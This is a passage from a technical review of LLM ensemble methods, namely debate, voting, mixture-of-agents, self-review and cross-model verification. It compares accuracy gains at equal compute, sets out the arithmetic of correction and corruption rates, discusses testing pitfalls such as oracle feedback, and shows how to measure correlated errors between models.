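The argument assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Debaters in the mathematical model only count answers, whereas real ones read each other's reasoning. If an AI model can recognise a correct solution that it failed to find, right answers will spread more easily than wrong ones. The urn example also assumes that all debaters start with the same beliefs, which doesn't fit a team of strong and weak models.

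If real debates were martingales, answers would change from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. Ferreira and colleagues found that 7.6 percent of individual answers changed for the better and 4.0 percent for the worse. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, recorded 6,925 debates between three copies of a model, which is close to the situation the theory describes. The majority answer went from right to wrong 253 times. Keeping the first majority answer would have prevented 251 of those losses but given up 804 corrections. Debate therefore improved on the first vote's accuracy by about eight percentage points, which the simple theory can't explain.

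Results for individual models vary more. Rough calculations from the rates in *The Cost of Consensus* show how the last round of debate changed the accuracy of individual copies. Qwen's accuracy stayed at about 60 percent on the exam questions, consistent with a martingale, but rose from about 50 to 56 percent on GSM-Hard. Ministral's fell from about 19 to 14 percent on GSM-Hard.

Discussion can improve answers and still be a poor use of compute. Li and colleagues compared the majority answer at the end of each debate with a vote over the first three answers, but the debate had produced twelve answers by then. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, debaters also fixed more answers than they spoiled, but a vote over nine separate answers did just as well as the debate. Discussion helps more than the martingale argument implies, but most of these tests support the recommendation drawn from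 it, which is to try voting first.

### Equal thinking budgets

Debate and voting both use several model calls. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested whether one long call could do as well. They limited the total number of thinking tokens, which a model writes as working before its answer. A single model could use the whole allowance, while the agents in a multi-agent setup had to divide it. Each question required a chain of facts, such as a person, that person's employer and the city where the employer was founded.

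The tests used four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a single model averaged 41.8 percent, a debate 38.8 percent, and a sequence of agents that each handled one step 37.9 percent. With 10,000 tokens, the single model scored 42.6 percent and debate 42.0 percent. Debate did better only when the limit was very low. At 100 tokens, it scored 37.0 percent and the single model 29.0 percent, but that limit leaves almost no room to reason.

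The token allowance was a maximum, and the single models often used much less. On one of the two question sets, with 10,000 tokens available, the DeepSeek model used 724 on average and scored 41.7 percent. Debates using the same model took more tokens, 2,506 on average, and scored lower, at 36.0 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. On the same question set, with a 5,000-token allowance, its debates scored 47.0 percent and a single call scored 41.9 percent. The single call scored 45.5 percent when the model was also told to consider several interpretations before answering, so much of debate's lead may have come from getting the model to think longer.

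Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument in favour of a single model. Let C be everything in a single model's context when it answers, M the messages that agents pass to one another, and Y the right answer. If the agents write M using only C, then M can't contain more information about Y than C does. This is the data-processing inequality, written I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent that has C could write M itself and then use any method that finds the right answer from M, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than that of an agent that has only M.

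This result is about the best possible reader of C, and a language model may be far from that. For example, the question "What is 847 times 369?" contains all the information needed to answer it. A message with the product adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it saves the reader the calculation. So the inequality doesn't show that messages are useless to a model with limited ability or time.

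The argument also applies mainly to dividing one model's work among copies of itself, and much less to adding a different model. Suppose the question is who designed an obscure bridge, and model B learned the name in training but model A didn't. B's reply gives A information it couldn't get by rereading the question. M now depends on B's training as well as on C, so the inequality no longer applies. The same is true if B has a skill that A lacks.

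Tran and Kiela point out another limit, which is that models don't use everything in a long or confusing text. They tested this by damaging the input to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with a mask symbol, the single model scored 23.4 percent and the sequence of agents scored 22.1. When they masked 70 percent, the agents led by 23.1 to 22.0. Substituting random words produced a clearer reversal. But when they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences, the single model was still ahead at the highest level of damage. Several agents may cope better with badly corrupted text, but their lead under masking was only about one point.

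### Evidence for debate and merging

Wunderlich and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that some arrangements use compute better than voting. They ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and varied the number of samples, agents, rounds and layers. A single answer scored 64.3 percent. Within a budget of about 20 times the estimated processing time of a single answer, the best vote scored 68.7 percent, the best debate 70.0 percent and the best mixture-of-agents system 71.4 percent.

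This test covered more subjects than Huang and colleagues' and included many sizes of debate instead of one. Voting stopped improving at about ten samples, so more votes would probably not have closed the gap. Mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest version tested, in which five drafts passed through three layers before a final merge. It also did best on BIG-Bench Hard, a second set of reasoning tasks. But voting was best when the compute available was less than about three times that of a single answer.

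Merging may do better than voting because an aggregator can follow one good draft even when most of the drafts are wrong. Unlike in a debate, the text each layer reads also doesn't keep growing.

However, the leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points are only 13 and 27 questions out of 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of almost three points. The researchers also picked the best version of each method on the same questions used for the reported scores. Voting varies only in the number of samples, while debate and mixture-of-agents have two settings each, so they had more chances to score high by luck. Voting would also compare better if the methods were given equal total tokens instead of equal processing time.

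Ferreira and colleagues got the opposite result on MMLU-Pro. Averaged over their 23 models, voting scored 62.8 percent and debate 60.8. The number of agents and rounds may explain part of the disagreement. The best debate in Wunderlich and colleagues' experiment had four agents and two rounds, and extra rounds rarely helped. Ferreira and colleagues always used three rounds in their main comparison, although their data suggest that the third added little. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 percent before discussion to 87.2 after one exchange, then stayed between 87.0 and 87.5. A developer who wants to test debate fairly should therefore try more agents with a single exchange.

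Wunderlich and colleagues' main results support discussion and merging as ways to use compute. They aren't evidence for adding a second model, because they all come from a single model.

In other experiments, the best method depended on the model and the task. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) limited two small models to 960 generated tokens per question. Within that limit, the models could write a single answer, vote over three answers or hold a debate between two agents that a moderator decided. MuSiQue is one of the sets of chained questions that Tran and Kiela used.

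| Task and model | Single answer | Vote over three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate won only for Llama on MuSiQue, where it used several times as many tokens as the vote, although both had the same limit. But the methods succeeded on different questions, so choosing the right one for each question would have raised Llama's MuSiQue score to 57.7 percent.

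Disagreement among the votes is a partial guide to that choice, though no system can make it perfectly. When all three of Llama's answers differed, debate corrected 16 of the vote's errors and made two right answers wrong. When all three agreed, it corrected 17 errors and made 18 right answers wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore tried voting first and holding a debate only when all three answers differed. This beat the best fixed method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but both gains were small enough to be due to chance. The rule also cannot correct a wrong answer that all three votes share.

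### Faults that look like results

A debate can fail for technical reasons unrelated to the quality of the discussion. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once, and a debate's transcript gets longer with each round. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, five models that write very long reasoning filled their windows and had no room left for an answer. The scoring program counted the empty replies as wrong. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated, 93 to 100 percent of the final replies were empty on three of the tasks.

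These faults made debate appear 1.84 points worse than voting. After the researchers repeated the affected runs with a larger window, the difference was 0.06 points. A single result could change much more. On the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, one debate by Qwen3.5-27B scored 24 percent with a small window and 82 percent with a large one.

Limits on output length can cause similar problems. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that a limit of 350 tokens per reply made 82.2 percent of Ministral's answers to the exam questions unusable, because the model ran out of space before stating an answer. A team of ten therefore had fewer than two usable votes on average. The researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for those questions but kept it at 350 for GSM-Hard, so Ministral's collapse to 20.7 percent on GSM-Hard, the study's most dramatic result, may be partly due to the limit. Hu and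 colleagues allowed each debater only 192 tokens for its first answer, while a single answer could use all 960. That may have hurt Llama's debates on GSM8K, where solutions take several lines.

Faults can also hurt voting, as the limit on thinking tokens did in Ferreira and colleagues' first runs on GPQA Diamond. A similar fault may still affect their MMLU-Pro results, where Qwen3.5-9B scored 72 percent alone but 61 percent with a vote over nine answers. Voting can lower accuracy on questions that a model usually gets wrong, but an 11-point drop in a model this accurate suggests that some answers went missing.

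Some companies' interfaces accept a thinking budget without enforcing it. Google describes Gemini's budget as a guide, and Tran and Kiela found that usage often bore little relation to it. When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked alone with a requested budget of 10,000 tokens, its reported usage averaged 1,687 tokens, and its visible thinking text was only about 359 tokens long. Requesting more than 1,000 tokens did not make that text longer.

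The models also exceeded small budgets, by amounts that differed between single-model and multi-agent setups. With a requested budget of 100 tokens on one question set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was 84 tokens when it worked alone and 281 when a sequence of agents shared the budget. The agents scored 65.4 percent and the single model 36.8 percent, but the agents used more than three times as many tokens, so this was not a comparison at equal compute.

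Testers would reveal most of these problems if they reported, for every arm, the tokens actually used and the number of replies that were empty, cut off or unreadable. If one arm has many more failed replies than another, the scores aren't comparable until someone fixes the cause.

### Stronger models

Extra agents may become less useful as models improve, since a better model makes fewer errors for them to fix. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied agents that use tools to complete longer tasks. They found that adding agents tended to bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeded about 45 percent of the time. Several agents did better than one at financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, but worse at planning tasks in which every step depends on the last. The 45 percent figure comes from particular tasks and isn't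 a general law, since voting and debate still helped models that scored well above it in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment.

Tran and Kiela compared a single model with a sequence of agents across five versions of Gemini, with no limit on thinking. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 34.7 percent alone and 30.8 percent as a sequence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.9 and 39.6, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1 and 48.9. The sequence never outscored the single model. The test didn't include debate or voting.

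Switching to a stronger model can raise accuracy more than combining a weaker model's answers. In Wunderlich and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored below 53 percent on MMLU-Pro however they combined its answers. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.3 percent with a single answer, using less compute than the largest arrangements of the small model.

Other results suggest that discussion could become more useful with stronger models. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, only three-model teams made up of strong models did significantly better by debating than by voting. In a follow-up by Li and colleagues, reasoning models either debated or revised alone, starting from the same first answers. The debaters ended with more correct answers, unlike the small models in *The Cost of Consensus*. In a preliminary test in that paper, however, copies of a 32-billion-parameter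 Qwen model adopted the most common answer 95.4 percent of the time, more often than any of the smaller models.

None of these studies compares debate with voting at equal compute on the strongest models of late 2026. Most used small open models because they are cheap enough to run thousands of times and still make enough mistakes to measure. A developer using a current frontier model can't assume that these results carry over, and would need to run the comparison on tasks the model still often gets wrong.

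## Counting the answers a reviewer fixes and the answers it spoils

Like a debate, a review can correct some answers and spoil others. Comparing the scores before and after review shows only the net effect. A reviewer that fixes 10 answers and spoils none raises the score as much as one that fixes 60 and spoils 50, but the second reviewer could easily lower the score on a slightly different set of questions.

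### How the two rates combine

Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right. A reviewer then fixes 10 of the 25 wrong answers, a correction rate of 40 percent, and spoils 3 of the 75 right ones, a corruption rate of 4 percent. The score rises to 82 percent. Now suppose a better model gets 95 questions right and the reviewer's two rates stay the same. The reviewer fixes 2 of the 5 wrong answers and spoils about 4 of the 95 right ones, so the score falls to about 93 percent.

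Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes this as an equation. Let p0 be the accuracy before review, p1 the accuracy after it, c the correction rate and γ the corruption rate. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p0 of the total, and review fixes a fraction c of them, which adds (1 − p0)c to the accuracy. Right answers make up a share p0, and review spoils a fraction γ of them, which subtracts p0γ. So:

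p1 − p0 = (1 − p0)c − p0γ

This is arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any set of questions scored by the same rule before and after review, regardless of how the models behave.

Review raises the score when the first term is larger than the second, so c/γ must be greater than p0/(1 − p0). The correction rate must be more than 3 times the corruption rate at 75 percent accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95 percent. In the example it is 10 times as high, so the same reviewer raises the weaker model's score and lowers the stronger model's. At 95 percent accuracy, a reviewer that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers the score even if it fixes every error.

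In practice, the rates will change with the model. The errors a stronger model still makes are probably harder to fix, which would make review even less useful. A developer who upgrades the model that writes the answers should therefore measure both rates again.

The equation also suggests that if a system repeats the review and the rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards c/(c + γ), the level at which fixes and spoiled answers balance. In the example that level is about 91 percent, so repeated review would slowly raise the first model's score and lower the second's towards 91. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* gives a formula of this kind and reports that it closely matches measured accuracy across a range of models. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the break-even condition as a stopping rule, running another round only while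 c/γ is above p/(1 − p), where p is the current accuracy.

In Reitich's main example, Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again after seeing the other model's worked solution. This is a different kind of second call because it involves no critique.

| Model giving the final answer | Right alone | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right after seeing the other's solution |
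|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 419 (83.8%) | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 337 (67.4%) |
| Mistral | 173 (34.6%) | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 426 (85.2%) |

Llama spoiled so many right answers that it would have lost accuracy even if it had fixed all 81 of its errors. Mistral gained 50.6 points, but most of that gain came from access to a much better model. Llama alone scored 83.8 percent, so the successful combination beat it by only 1.4 points, or seven problems.

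The rates at which a reviewer fixes and spoils answers depend on the whole set-up, including everything in the prompt. In another of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it worked from the program alone and 100 when the prompt also included help written by another model.

### Oracle feedback and other unfair tests

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems. It got 191 right at first, 183 after one round of review and 178 after two. In another version, the software compared each answer with the answer key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. The score then rose from 191 to 195.

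Oracle feedback is information from the answer key that reaches the system during a test but would be unavailable in real use. Here, the test used the key only to decide when to stop revising, without showing GPT-4 the right answer. This still made the corruption rate zero, because no right answer went back for revision. As Reitich points out, the gain therefore consists of exactly four corrections.

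The result without the key is harder to interpret because the published totals give only the net change. Nine answers were wrong before review, and review spoiled eight more than it fixed. GPT-4 could have fixed none and spoiled eight, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17, so its correction rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

Oracle feedback, which uses the answer key to determine when to stop revising, is especially misleading on multiple-choice questions. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 scored 75.8 percent at first, 89.7 percent with oracle feedback, and 38.1 percent after one round of review without it. The questions have five options, and oracle feedback was used for up to two revisions. A program that picked at random among the untried options each time would therefore fix half of the errors and reach 87.9 percent, achieving nearly all of the apparent gain without any ability to review.

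The wording of the review prompt affects the corruption rate. GPT-3.5's collapse followed a prompt to find problems with its answer, which may push a model to change a right answer. On GSM8K, Llama 2 fell from 62.0 to 43.5 percent when prompted to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0 percent when prompted to verify whether the answer was correct. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings on each of two models, and all of them lowered accuracy.

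Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, listed the ways earlier studies had set up their tests to favour self-correction. Some used the answer key, either to decide when to stop revising or to tell the model whether its answer was right. Others used a weak first prompt. For example, studies of toxic text often asked for harmless writing only at the review stage, which made the comparison with the first draft unfair.

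Huang and colleagues tested the effect of a weak first prompt in a Self-Refine task where the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to use all of them. When they reran the task with GPT-3.5, the first drafts covered 53.0 percent of the concepts and the revised drafts covered 61.1 percent. After they added the missing instruction, the first drafts covered 81.8 percent, and revision lowered that to 75.1 percent.

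Giving the reviewer extra tools or training can cause the same problem. Some studies in the survey let the model search the web only when it reviewed its answer, or trained the reviewing model more heavily than the one that wrote the first draft. Kamoi and colleagues say a fair test of correction should start from the best first answer the model can write with everything the reviewer can use. They make an exception for tools that run code, since the model has to write a program before it can run it.

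The same rule applies when a different model does the reviewing. If model B can search the web and model A can't, the test needs an arm in which A searches the web and no one reviews its answer. Otherwise, a gain from the search could be mistaken for a gain from the review.

By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence, in work published up to May 2024, that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Prompting did work on some tasks whose answers are easier to check than to produce. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

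### Self-review in newer models

Reasoning models already check their work before they answer, which leaves less for a separate review to find. *First Try Matters* (2025) measured this checking as the reasoning that follows a model's first candidate answer. That reasoning used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the model's tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percent.

Newer models nevertheless do better at self-review than GPT-4 did in 2023, at least on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, and self-review raised the combined score on every benchmark. It worked best on logic problems in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a long formula comes out true. Solutions to these problems are much easier to check than to find. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6 to 93.6 percent on them and spoiled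 no right answers.

On other tasks, models fixed and spoiled many answers even though their overall scores changed little. Haiku 4.5's accuracy on multiple-choice reasoning questions fell from 35.0 to 34.5 percent. It fixed its answers to 12.75 percent of the questions and spoiled its answers to 13.25 percent, which was 38 percent of the answers it had right at first. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-level test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.2 points by fixing 10.6 percent and spoiling 9.3 percent. Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer only with a single first answer, not with a vote among several answers using the same amount of compute.

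In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) found that self-review had mixed results across 29 open models, including some reasoning models. It lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. One reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fixed 27 GSM8K answers and spoiled 31, although about half of its first attempts had hit a limit on reasoning length. On the cause-and-effect questions, it fixed 213 answers and spoiled 49.

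In the largest GSM8K gain that Zhang highlights, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4 to 43.0 percent, even though it spoiled 19 percent of its right answers. The starting score is suspiciously low, since a small Llama model scored 81.3 percent on GSM8K in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Many of the first responses may have contained the right number in a form that the scoring program couldn't parse, so the gain may not be a gain in reasoning.

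As *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) shows, a model that runs out of tokens before stating its answer can state that same answer on review, and the score records a correction. If the second response is the unreadable one, the score records a spoiled answer.

The researchers separated cases in which both answers were readable from cases in which only one was. In the 12 tests where a substantial share of first answers were unreadable, changes in readability affected the score more than real changes of answer. In a small additional test on two much larger models, accuracy appeared to rise by up to 27.5 points, but the net change was zero every time among questions with two readable answers.

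### Tanveer's comparison of three reviewers

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes a blind spot in which models reliably fix an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else but fail to fix the same error in their own output. This is one reason to expect more from an outside reviewer, but it supports presenting the answer as someone else's work, which a developer can do without adding a second model.

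*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compared self-review with review by two outside models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same 100 solutions: Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Each reviewer saw the problem and the last part of the solution, then accepted the solution or rejected it with a critique. After a rejection, Flash-Lite read the critique and wrote one revision, which became the final answer.

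| | No review | Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers fixed | | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answers spoiled | | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 52% | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Tokens per problem | 668 | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

Flash-Lite found more of the errors in its own answers than gpt-oss-20b did, so it showed no sign of a blind spot. But it also rejected 35 percent of its right answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected only 2 percent of them. The gain from gpt-oss-20b's reviews is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain from self-review and the six-point difference between the two reviewers could be.

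Most of Flash-Lite's mistaken critiques did no harm because it didn't follow them when it revised. Of the 18 right answers it rejected as a reviewer, it kept 15 and changed 3 to wrong ones. In one case, it changed the right answer, 17, to 7 after a critique based on the claim that some of the circles in the problem must coincide. If it had changed all 18 right answers to wrong ones and still made its nine corrections, its score would have been 43 percent, well below the score without review. The low corruption rate therefore depended on Flash-Lite keeping most of its right answers despite the critiques. The same reviewer could do much more damage if paired with a model that follows criticism more readily.

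Finding an error often didn't lead to a right answer. When Flash-Lite rejected 41 of its own wrong answers, it fixed 9, replaced 23 with different wrong answers and left 9 unchanged. After critiques from gpt-oss-20b, it fixed 12 of 27 wrong answers, replaced 12 with different wrong answers and left 3 unchanged. The outside critiques seem to have been more useful, but the samples are small.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 problems gpt-oss-20b could solve alone. Without that score, readers can't compare the combination with its best single member, because gpt-oss-20b might have solved more than 64 percent by itself. The omission also weakens the title's claim about the reviewer's capability, since the paper calls gpt-oss-20b a mid-tier model without measuring its ability on these problems. As in Song's experiment, the reviewers differed in both ability and family, so the results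 can't separate the effects of the two.

The experiment also had no vote at equal compute. With gpt-oss-20b's reviews, each problem took enough tokens for about five separate answers from Flash-Lite.

About 16 percent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews broke off at a usage limit, and the software counted them as acceptances, so the model may be better at finding errors than the table suggests. Llama accepted almost everything, but with a longer prompt it had mostly returned empty text, so its failure may be due as much to the prompt as to the model.

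### Whether good solvers make good reviewers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested many more pairs, using 37 open models and nine sets of questions. Their reviewers, which they call verifiers, only accept or reject an answer. After a rejection, the model that wrote the answer starts over without seeing a critique.

Verifier gain measures the benefit of a verifier as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a verifier accepts 54 of those along with 16 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 70 accepted answers, or 77 percent, are right, and the verifier gain is 17 percentage points. Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the model could keep trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Experiments with up to ten attempts broadly matched the estimates.

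On average, verification helped most when models checked answers from other families, less when they checked answers from other models in their own family, and least when they checked their own. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions resembled those they would have written, which fits the idea that similar models make similar errors. Training for reasoning made verifiers more useful for checking other families' answers and less useful for checking their own. One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their own work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 or 2 percent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

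These averages may exaggerate the advantage of an outside verifier. When a strong model checks its own answers, few are wrong, so it has little to fix. When it checks answers from other families, many come from weaker models, so it has much more to fix. A fairer comparison would give each set of answers to an inside and an outside verifier of equal ability, and would also include the verifier's own answers.

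Verifier gain can also rank reviewers differently from a test in which the author revises. In Tanveer's experiment, Flash-Lite, reviewing its own answers, accepted 34 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so 83 percent of what it accepted was right. gpt-oss-20b accepted 51 right answers and 21 wrong ones, or 71 percent right. Self-review therefore had the higher verifier gain, 31 points against 19, even though it led to the lower final score. Rejecting a right answer only uses more compute when the system can make unlimited new attempts, but when the author has to respond to a mistaken critique, it can change a right answer to a wrong one. A developer therefore has to test a reviewer in the same kind of system that will use it.

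Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Models that were better at solving problems also judged answers more accurately, but this didn't make them more useful as reviewers of their own work.

*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives an example of two models that were equally good at solving problems but not at reviewing answers. Haiku 5.5 answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and got 786 right. The two reviewers then read its answers and reasons and gave their own final answers.

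| Reviewer | Right alone | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right after reading the drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The two reviewers fixed almost the same number of errors, but Haiku 4.5 spoiled nearly twice as many right answers as GPT-5.4-mini. Haiku 4.5 would have gotten 41 more answers right without seeing the drafts. GPT-5.4-mini scored 27 answers higher than the drafts, but only 10 higher than it did without them.

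Bui and Mai repeated this with each of four models writing the drafts. They compared two ways of deciding whether to use a reviewer, and which one, then tested the choices on new questions. Choosing by the models' solo scores led to 76.8 percent accuracy, and choosing by the final answers after review led to 79.7 percent. The second method used no reviewer for two of the four draft writers. When a model's unaided answers were also an option, the choices averaged 80.3 percent, the same as the best single model. Review by the right model sometimes helped, but on average this experiment gives little reason to prefer it to the best model alone.

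### What to record for every answer

Two reviewers with the same total score can fix and spoil different numbers of answers, so a log of individual answers is still needed. Bui and Mai also tested three review prompts on 512 questions about numerical tables, and two of them each raised the number of right answers from 154 to 168. One fixed 79 and spoiled 65, while the other fixed 49 and spoiled 35. The second would be safer unless a developer had a way to block bad changes, in which case the first would be a better starting point.

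To measure the two rates, a tester has to score the system's answers to the same questions before and after review, using the same rule both times. The rule can be a match with the answer key, a set of software tests or any other criterion fixed in advance. If the tester instead bases the second score on whether the reviewer labelled each answer correctly, the results are rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

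| Record for each question | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Type and difficulty of the question | Whether review helps on some kinds of question and harms on others |
| First answer, marked right, wrong or unreadable | The starting accuracy, and corrections that only repair the format |
| Reviewer's model and prompt, and all the information it received | Oracle feedback, or tools that the first model lacked |
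| Reviewer's verdict and critique | Missed errors and false rejections |
| Final answer, marked right, wrong or unreadable | Answers that review fixed or spoiled |
| Whether the author changed its answer after a rejection | Mistaken critiques that did no harm because the author ignored them |
| Reviewer's own answer, given before it sees the first one | Whether the reviewer would do as well alone |
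| Tokens used, and any empty or incomplete reply | The compute for each arm, and technical failures counted as approvals |

The log should record the type of question because rates from one mix of questions may not predict the result on another. Reitich found that a single pair of rates, averaged over easy and hard arithmetic, could give poor predictions when the mix changed. Separate rates for each level of difficulty reduced the average error.

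If right answers are expensive to obtain, a tester can save money by checking only the answers that changed. These checks show how many answers the reviewer fixed or spoiled and whether review helped, but not the rates of fixing and spoiling or the overall accuracy. In a test on 48 reports about electricity demand, Bui and Mai compared two methods of choosing the published figure. The methods agreed on 43 reports, and checking the other five showed that they were equally accurate. Checking all 48 showed that each method was right on only eight.

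## Measuring whether two models fail on the same questions

In Bui and Mai's test on electricity reports, the two methods agreed on 43 reports, but each was right on only eight, so they must have agreed on a wrong figure at least 35 times. Agreement between two models is evidence for an answer only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, because a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first will agree with its wrong answers.

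### The chance that both models fail

Call the two models' error rates e1 and e2. If their errors are independent, both models fail on a share e1·e2 of the questions. In general, the share is:

P(both fail) = e1·e2 + φ√(e1(1 − e1)e2(1 − e2))

φ (phi) is the correlation between the models' errors, with each wrong answer recorded as 1 and each right answer as 0. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two models and any set of questions.

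Suppose each model fails on 10 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0.5, both fail on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. A developer who assumed independence would underestimate joint failures by a factor of more than five. The same calculation applies to two safety filters that can both miss the same harmful output.

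The correlation also determines how likely an answer is to be right when both models give it. On questions with two options, independent models that each have a 10 percent error rate agree on 82 of 100 questions and are right on 81 of those, or 98.8 percent. With φ at 0.5, they agree on 91 and are right on 85.5, or 94 percent. Accepting only agreed answers would therefore cut the error rate from 10 percent to 6, instead of to about 1. Agreement is stronger evidence on questions with many possible answers, because two models that both fail may give different wrong answers.

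### Estimating the overlap from a shared test set

To measure φ, a tester gives both models the same questions, marks the answers by the same rule and counts four groups. Here are invented counts for 1,000 questions with four options each:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 855 | 45 |
| A wrong | 45 | 55 |

Suppose the models chose the same wrong option on 33 of the 55 questions they both got wrong. Researchers have summarised counts like these in several ways.

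| Measure | Value here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with the same answer | 88.8% | Accurate models agree often even if their errors are independent (81.3% here) |
| Correlation of errors (φ) | 0.50 | Whether the wrong answers match |
| Error consistency | 0.50 | Whether the wrong answers match |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | How often both err |
| Chance-adjusted agreement (CAPA) | 0.40 | Whether a high score comes from joint failures or from matching wrong answers |

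The two models here are both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions, compared with 82 percent expected for independent models with the same accuracy. Error consistency is the difference between these shares divided by the largest possible difference, (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Error consistency equals φ whenever the two models' error rates are equal.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed CAPA, a measure that makes the same kind of adjustment but counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It can also use the probability that each model gives to every option. This helps when one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, because the models choose different answers but hardly differ. If a company doesn't reveal the probabilities, a tester can calculate CAPA from the chosen options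 alone, as in the table.

The right measure depends on how the system uses the two models. A vote can still succeed when both models fail if their wrong answers differ, so it matters how often those answers match. If both models only accept or reject something, only joint failures matter. Publishing the four counts helps because φ is hard to compare between pairs of models. If A fails on 10 percent of questions and B on 30 percent, φ can't exceed 0.51, even if B fails on every question that A fails on.

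Two models can have a high φ without sharing a misconception, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models are always right on 80 percent of the questions, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of being right on the rest. Each then fails on 10 percent of all questions and both fail on 5 percent, which gives a φ of 0.44. A more realistic baseline than zero is the correlation between two samples from the same model, since resampling is the simpler alternative to adding a second model. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families.

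Marking mistakes also inflate the overlap. On six science questions, all four of Liu's models gave the same answer and the scoring program marked it wrong, but two of those six answers were correct and only formatted differently, so testers should read through the joint failures. The test set also has to be large enough to contain enough joint failures. With 100 questions, the invented models would fail together on only five or six, so one or two unusual questions would change φ noticeably.

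### Programs that people wrote separately

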